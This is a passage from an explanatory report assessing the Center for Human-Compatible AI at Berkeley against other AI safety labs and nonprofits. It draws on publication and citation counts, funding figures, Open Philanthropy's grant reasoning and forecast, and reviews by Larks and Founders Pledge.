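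Counting only highly cited articles changes the order again. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most AI safety articles. Among highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten.

A single paper can dominate a citation count. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations, but note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training language models that has about 13,000. Including it would raise the company's total by almost three-quarters. Berkeley's generative AI papers averaged 23 citations, compared with OpenAI's 278, but companies can choose to publish only their most important work, and their famous products draw attention to it. Citations mainly measure how much other researchers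 discuss a paper. For a center like CHAI, MMLU could outweigh dozens of papers on assistance games, whatever the quality of those papers.

### CHAI beside two Berkeley labs and two nonprofits

Comparing CHAI with groups of similar size and purpose would be fairer. The researcher numbers below come from a 2025 estimate of the AI safety field's size, based partly on organizations' websites.

| Group | Type | Researchers (full-time equivalent) | Known money | Main work | Where it publishes |
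|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | University-hosted center | 10 | $2.4 million a year from its main grant | Assistance games, attacks on AI systems | Mostly large AI conferences and their workshops |
| Steinhardt's lab | Department group | 9 | $2.6 million over three years, for computing | Tests of language models and image recognition | Machine learning and computer vision conferences |
| Dragan's lab | Department group | Not estimated | $775,000 gift in 2025 | Robots and AI systems that work with people | Machine learning and robotics conferences |
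| MIRI | Independent nonprofit | 10, until 2024 | Private donations | Mathematical theory of AI agents | Technical reports, online posts and some academic papers |
| FAR.AI | Independent nonprofit | 15 | Over $30 million in commitments in 2025 | Attacks on AI systems and defenses against them | Machine learning conferences and preprints |

The estimates of ten researchers at CHAI and nine in Steinhardt's lab probably count different kinds of people. CHAI's staff page lists about ten scientists, engineers and research fellows, so its estimate seems to leave out its 21 doctoral students. A department group has few employees of that kind, and most of the nine in Steinhardt's lab are probably students. CHAI produced 3.6 papers a year for each of the ten researchers, but 1.2 for each of the roughly 30 graduate students and postdocs it reported in 2022.

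Funding is also hard to match to papers. Open Philanthropy's award to Steinhardt's lab was for computing and averaged about $860,000 a year, more than a third of the yearly average of CHAI's main grant. It did not cover the students' pay, and other Berkeley researchers may have shared the computers, so dividing the award by the lab's number of papers would not give the cost per paper. Nothing connects the award to MMLU, which ICLR published in 2021.

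Dragan's gift came in February 2025, so it cannot have paid for the papers in CHAI's earlier reports. Those reports show how closely her lab and the center overlap. She was an author of at least nine papers listed for the 18 months to December 2021. She also co-wrote four of the 11 papers listed for graduate students in the following report, all with the doctoral student Micah Carroll.

Counting those papers under Dragan's lab instead of CHAI would make the department group look more productive and the center less so, without changing who did the research. The center may have paid Carroll while the lab supervised him, or the reverse. Publication lists therefore can't show whether Berkeley's department groups outperformed its center.

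The nonprofits are easier to separate from CHAI. FAR.AI counted 13 academic papers in an end-of-year review, fewer than CHAI claimed for a year. But FAR.AI started with far fewer employees than CHAI had students and affiliates, and 13 papers by an organization's own staff may represent more work than a longer list that includes affiliates. The $30 million committed to FAR.AI came in 2025 and pays for events and other programs as well as research, so it can't be matched to those papers either.

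Alignment researchers do not need a university center to publish at the main machine learning conferences, although many of them learned to write such papers at universities. FAR.AI researchers published the Go attack with Berkeley researchers at ICML in 2023, then continued the work without Berkeley. MATS also led more conference papers than Google DeepMind in the 2026 count.

MIRI is the hardest to compare. Its main subject is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers in the 2026 count are about agent foundations, while 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. A theorist who worked for three years on one proof would have a low count even if the proof were important. CHAI's theorists have the same disadvantage, so its total depends partly on how many of its people run experiments.

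### Work that paper counts miss

CHAI sent most of its research to selective mainstream conferences, which these counts cover, because Russell wanted the wider field to adopt the center's approach, not just a small safety community. Students who hoped to become professors also needed such papers. A nonprofit whose readers already work on AI safety can reach them faster with a blog post.

Including blog posts can turn a decline in publication counts into a rise. In Riedel and Deibel's database, the number of formal technical papers from all organizations fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but the total including blog posts and other web content rose from 125 to 161. The database covers posts unevenly, and a post usually contains less research than a paper, so the rise is not good evidence that the field did more work. But it shows that a count of formal papers can miss a large and growing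 part of what researchers write.

This rule particularly disadvantages AI Impacts, because it publishes much of its research on its own blog and wiki. Riedel and Deibel included only its featured articles. They also warned readers to take particular care with MIRI and BERI, which support research in unusual ways. For example, BERI may have paid for an engineer or a computer that helped produce a CHAI paper without being listed as an author's employer.

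Publication counts miss research that is kept private. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would leave most of its new results unpublished by default, partly because it thought publishing them might help others build dangerous systems. A fall in its papers after that date would be a poor measure of how much work its staff did. The policy also left outsiders with no good way to check whether the private work was valuable, which is a serious drawback for donors even if the secrecy was justified.

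Newer subjects may also be underrepresented at conferences. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with about ten researchers, specializes in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. The 2026 count included only nine control papers in total, possibly because few people work on the subject or because they prefer to publish elsewhere.

University centers also produce work that isn't included in publication counts. Jonathan Stray, CHAI's senior scientist, helped write a brief for a US Supreme Court case on whether websites are liable for what their algorithms recommend, and Russell reported that the brief came up in oral argument. CHAI researchers and their colleagues also released *imitation*, a software package for teaching machines from demonstrations. The paper describing it counts once, however many researchers use the code. Riedel and Deibel exclude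 popular books, which probably rules out Russell's *Human Compatible*, although they include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for its research content.

Even counts of formal research by large companies have gaps. A reader of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* objected that it had missed about half the output of one Google DeepMind team. If a count can miss that much of a well-known team's work, a small difference between a center's count and a nonprofit's is very weak evidence that one publishes more than the other.

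### CHAI in a much larger field

The clearest trend in these counts is the growth of the field around CHAI. The conferences in the 2026 count published nine safety papers in 2019, when the center was three years old, and the first two of 2026 published 999. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. Some of this growth may reflect changes in what researchers call safety, but a hundredfold increase is too large for that to be the main explanation.

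CHAI would have had to grow much larger to keep its early share. According to the 2025 estimate, there were about 600 full-time technical safety researchers, up from 300 in 2022. CHAI's ten would be less than 2 percent of them. Its share of the total could have fallen even if it had become more productive every year.

Most of the new papers came from outside the organizations and funders that the 2026 count tracked. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 papers (16 percent) whose full text was available in 2026. Many of the other authors presumably work in ordinary department groups that aren't known as safety organizations.

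Those groups are easy to overlook. One critic of the 2025 estimate, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that it misses academics whose groups don't call themselves safety organizations. The estimate includes Steinhardt's lab and Song's group at Berkeley but not Dragan's. A count that starts from a list of names will nearly always include a center with a website and a director, but may miss a professor with five students.

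## How funders and outside reviewers judged the centers

The best-explained judgment of an alignment center is Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to fund CHAI, and some later reviewers borrowed from its reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to become an established research field. It expected a center to make the subject easier to discuss, learn about and build a career in, give committed researchers more time to work on it, and secure its place within machine learning.

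CHAI's history gives some support to the claim about careers, but cases such as Rohin Shah's suggest that the center did more to help people act on an interest in safety they already had than to create that interest.

Donations let postdocs and scientists do research without teaching, but nobody has published data on how the founding professors divided their time before and after 2016.

MIT's decision to hire Dylan Hadfield-Menell is the best sign that AI alignment gained standing. The later boom in safety papers is weaker evidence, because the success of chatbots probably led more researchers to work on safety than any center did.

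Open Philanthropy's case also rested on Russell himself. It considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and thought he was an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. His commitment made it likely that the money would go to the intended subject, but it also meant he would have done some of the work anyway.

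### What the history of other fields can support

Open Philanthropy also cited its impression, based on a historical investigation still in progress, that new academic centers were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields." Luke Muehlhauser, who carried out the investigation, announced the results eight months after the grant, in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017).

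The full study, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), covers eight fields and movements. Muehlhauser chose them mainly because they resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016 or because good sources were available. Bioethics is the only one he studied fairly thoroughly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement.

Bioethics is a good example of what a center can do. In the 1960s, new treatments and medical scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors' organizations mostly did not address. Philosophers and theologians took them up with funding from foundations and the government. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential texts. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20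 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, but he was not sure.

Centers also helped spread the economic analysis of law. After the subject was established at universities such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard, other law schools felt pressure to keep up. The Olin Foundation paid for programs and centers at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. A single alignment center at Berkeley would put much less pressure on rival universities.

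Muehlhauser looked at two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics (freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then tried to keep the advocates out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether this slowed either field, since doubts about whether the ideas could work may alone explain the slow growth.

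These two cases do not test the claim about centers, because in neither did a donor fund academic centers and then see the field fail. If 80 percent of successful fields and 80 percent of failed ones had received new centers, we could not use the funding of a center to predict whether a field would succeed.

Such failures were hard to find in Muehlhauser's sources. One was a casebook of what Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described as 100 of the "highest-achieving foundation initiatives." A review on the funder's website criticized the casebook for not comparing successes with failures.

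The slow-growing fields offer indirect support for CHAI. If hostility from neighboring scientists can hold a field back, it makes sense to put alignment researchers in a computer science department under someone who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. That is a better historical argument for CHAI than the fact that successful fields often had centers.

### A forecast with no published score

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder began attaching numerical forecasts to its decisions in early 2016 so it could check its judgment later. For CHAI, it gave a 50 percent chance that after two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

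Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the outcome of its CHAI forecast. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gave results only for the organization as a whole and for its areas of work. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 of them true or false, while another 487 were overdue for scoring. Prieto explained that the person who made a forecast usually scores it, often while considering a renewal. The 2021 renewal would have been a natural time to score the CHAI forecast, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the forecast when it explained that grant.

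Later figures suggest that the forecast was wrong. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, compared AI safety organizations every year from 2016 to 2021. The last comparison put CHAI's spending at $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept it well below plan. CHAI was probably smaller in 2018, so it is unlikely to have been spending $2 million a year by then, but the figures may leave out some money that Open Philanthropy would have counted, such as support through BERI.

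The reputation condition was much easier to meet, since one adviser's good opinion was enough. Missing the spending target would show only that CHAI grew more slowly than the funder had thought it might, not that its research was poor.

Scoring the forecast would also reveal little about Open Philanthropy's judgment. Prieto used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only somewhat better than answering 50 percent every time.

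Open Philanthropy forecast an even chance that the center would miss a fairly modest target, but still committed five years of funding. It evidently believed success would be valuable enough to justify the risk.

### Why the renewal is weak evidence

Open Philanthropy more than doubled its grant to CHAI in 2021, which looks like a sign of confidence from the organization that knew the center best. It had followed CHAI for more than four years and could have ended its support. It also risked more by increasing its funding than a reviewer does by praising the work.

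Open Philanthropy was judging CHAI, a center it had helped create. Refusing to renew would have threatened people's jobs and might have looked like an admission that the first grant was a mistake. Its public explanation of the renewal discussed CHAI's plans and did not assess what the center had already done. Such judgments can become circular. In one of Prieto's examples of a forecast, a staff member gave an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a certain grant, so the funder's own later decision would determine whether the forecast was right.

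Suppose good and mediocre centers are equally common, and a hypothetical funder renews 90 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the mediocre ones. A renewal would then raise the chance that a center was good from 50 percent to only 60 percent. A renewal from Open Philanthropy is therefore weak evidence that a center was good, unless Open Philanthropy was much more willing to drop mediocre centers than these invented rates assume.

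Other donors' support was not always an independent judgment either. Nick Beckstead investigated CHAI's 2021 grant renewal for Open Philanthropy. In 2017 he had also managed Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which gave CHAI a much smaller amount.

### The yearly reviews by Larks

The Larks reviews come closest to an independent comparison of centers and nonprofits. Larks read a large number of papers and compared each organization's output that year with its budget. Larks gave little weight to outreach and workshops, partly because papers are easier to judge and partly because Larks thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers. Larks used financial reserves to judge how urgently a group needed donations. Larks used no formula for the comparisons and admitted they were subjective.

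CHAI did well by these standards. In 2021 the reviewer thought it was better than many organizations at engaging with other academics, especially those doing the latest research outside safety. It produced so much work that the review could cover only a sample, though some of the work had little to do with threats to human existence.

MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In an early edition, Larks called its work a long-shot bet on a particular view of the future, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. In the 2018 edition, Larks left the choice to donors. They had more reason to support CHAI if they expected dangerous AI to grow out of existing machine learning, and MIRI if they wanted to reason directly about superintelligent machines.

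MIRI's secrecy made the comparison with CHAI harder because, as the reviewer noted, a group with nothing worth publishing could adopt the same policy. CHAI's papers were public, so donors could judge their value for themselves. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research program it had started in 2017 had been a disappointment.

The 2021 edition also gives financial figures for several groups, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit that studies AI and other dangers.

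| Organization | Type | Spent in 2020 | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | University-hosted center | $1.65 million | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | $11 million |
| CSER | University-hosted center | $0.85 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | Not given |
| MIRI | Independent nonprofit | $7.5 million | About the same | $6 million | $30 million |
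| GCRI | Independent nonprofit | $0.3 million | $0.4 million | $0.35 million | $0.6 million |

CHAI spent less than a quarter as much as MIRI in 2020. It also spent much less than its new grant provided per year on average, so estimates of its cost per paper based on the grant are too high. CHAI counted 54 papers in the 18 months to December 2021. Based on its spending, they cost about $38,000 each, rather than the $66,000 estimated from the grant.

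At the spending rate planned for 2022, CHAI's $11 million in reserves would have lasted into 2028, two years after its main grant was due to end. The reviewer expected the money to last about five years if CHAI grew faster. Leftover money is therefore a plausible reason CHAI was still hiring in January 2026.

The 2021 edition of the reviews also reported the ban on FHI's fundraising, which gave donors a warning more than two years before the institute closed. But FHI expected the ban to end in the new year, so a donor could easily have thought the problem was temporary.

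The reviews did not come from CHAI's main funder, but the reviewer had a mild preference for groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which counted against both CHAI and MIRI. More seriously, by 2021 the reviewer had acquired many conflicts of interest, could not disclose them all, and told readers to assume that one might exist for any organization in the review.

### Founders Pledge and later reviews

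By May 2021, CHAI was one of four organizations that Founders Pledge recommended to donors who wanted to protect the long-term future, according to the revision history of its EA Forum entry. Founders Pledge cited Open Philanthropy's opinion, as well as CHAI's research, training of new researchers, and influence on policy and public opinion. It thought an academic center was especially valuable because AI safety was controversial and needed academic legitimacy. It did not compare CHAI's results with those of nonprofits.

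The recommendation was less independent than it looks because Founders Pledge relied partly on Open Philanthropy, which had funded CHAI. Founders Pledge deferred to Daniel Dewey for evidence that CHAI was helping the field grow, citing suggestions that Open Philanthropy's staff had written for donors in 2017. Open Philanthropy names Dewey as the investigator of its 2019 supplement to CHAI. Founders Pledge also took its description of Russell's unusual commitment from Open Philanthropy's page on the 2016 grant. It disclosed that it had received several grants from Open Philanthropy, which it described as unrelated.

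Founders Pledge also overstated CHAI's main result. It credited the center with proving that assistance games lead to "provably beneficial" systems that necessarily defer to people, but Russell had called the off-switch result only a partial solution.

The two reviewers disagreed most sharply about publicity. Founders Pledge credited CHAI for Russell's popular book, his talks and *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons that drew more than 70 million views. The 2018 Larks review argued that taking AI policy to the general public probably did more harm than good, because it could turn AI researchers against safety. Muehlhauser's account of cryonics lends some support to this worry, though CHAI, unlike the early cryonics advocates, was also publishing technical work.

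In 2024 Founders Pledge recommended a different technical group, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that a CHAI student had helped to start. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names four organizations, one for each of Founders Pledge's priorities, and lists FAR.AI for technical safety research. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024) announced the research that June. The recommendation made FAR.AI a leading choice for the same kind of donor, but it does not show that Founders Pledge had compared the two groups and found CHAI worse. Founders Pledge was still evaluating other organizations, and CHAI may have needed the money less.

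No public ranking of centers and nonprofits seems to have replaced the Larks reviews. The closest successor, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, maps lines of research and is not mainly meant to direct donations. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), says that safety research had become so mainstream that it was hard to find everyone outside the compilers' online community. Such a map can miss an ordinary professor's work, so it would be a poor basis for ranking universities against nonprofits.

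### Whether academic incentives distort the work

The Larks reviews contain an example of how academic publishing can obscure safety research. In a 2021 paper, researchers at FHI and DeepMind proposed a machine that learns by imitating a teacher. It keeps several plausible models of the teacher and asks for help when their predictions differ, which limits the chance of a disastrous mistake. An online post explained that the work was about mesa-optimizers, trained systems that pursue goals of their own, but the paper never used the term. The reviewer suspected that academic referees were the reason and thought the omission made the paper's importance much harder to understand.

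In that case the researchers apparently changed only how they described the work. It would be worse if they avoided a subject because conferences were unlikely to accept it, which is a real danger for CHAI's postdocs because they need publications to get their next job. Peer review also does not reliably keep out weak safety research. The reviewer complained in 2018 that many published papers amounted to proposing that machines learn ethics from data.

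The best argument for publishing papers is that they make research easier to check. In 2017 the same reviewer criticized MIRI for leaving much of its work in online posts that potential funders and newcomers found hard to evaluate. A center can publish a formal paper for other computer scientists and explain its purpose more openly elsewhere, as the imitation researchers did. Donors can also fund scientists who do not want to become professors and so have less need to please conferences.

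### Speed

A doctorate is slow compared with AI progress. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it would grow about sixteenfold in a year, which is how long a student might take to finish one project. Anthropic's June estimate of a doubling about every four months was slower, but still implies eightfold growth in a year.

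The 2017 Larks review conceded that MIRI could fairly argue that the standard academic process was very inefficient and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities could not. People who expect the decisive period for AI safety to come within a few years have a stronger reason to be impatient with that process. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, when the most important questions may have changed.

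However, doctoral students do research long before they graduate. Adam Gleave worked on the Go attack and helped start FAR.AI while he was still a student. Mathematical results may also stay useful after current AI systems are replaced. These are good reasons to keep supporting students who are already productive, but weaker reasons to fund a beginner if the same money could help an experienced researcher move into alignment now.

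### Computing power and access to leading models

Open Philanthropy conceded that some projects need more than a professor, some students and a university's name when it paid for engineers at CHAI and later for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's lab. The grants also show that donors can supply part of what is missing. The researchers who studied the Go program KataGo needed a lot of computing, but they did not need a company's permission because the program was publicly available.

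Money cannot buy access to the inner workings of a company's private model. Academics have sometimes got around this by writing papers with company researchers. In 2021, researchers from FHI and OpenAI created TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and found that more advanced models gave false answers more often. The same year, CHAI and OpenAI researchers launched a competition to build programs that could follow loosely defined instructions in Minecraft, such as making a waterfall, with people judging the results.

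Joint projects of this kind depend on the company's goodwill. A company can choose its partners and withhold its newest model, and an academic who relies on the company may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it. The objection is therefore strongest for research on the most capable private systems, and much weaker for theory or for experiments on models that anyone can download.

### Whether a center's name adds anything

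The Larks reviewer valued research that nobody else was likely to do. The reviewer expected some safety problems to appear early and in mild form in commercial products, such as self-driving cars and Minecraft helpers, so companies would have their own reasons to solve them. CHAI later built a Minecraft helper. MIRI's mathematics was less likely to attract commercial interest. By this test, a dollar for CHAI may add less than its long list of papers suggests, because its professors or a company might have done some of the work anyway.

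The best reply to the objection that CHAI's work would have happened anyway is to point to the people it hired. A professor can write a paper on assistance games without a center, but is less likely to have the money to employ a logician or a journalist who studies recommender systems. CHAI also spent so much less than MIRI that it could still have been a good use of donors' money even if half of its 2020 output would have happened without it.

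Founders Pledge's argument about legitimacy implies that the name had some value of its own, especially in CHAI's first years. In 2017, a student who wanted to work on AI safety could point to a Berkeley center to persuade a skeptical supervisor. By 2026, the leading conferences had hundreds of safety papers, so a student would have had much less need to do this.
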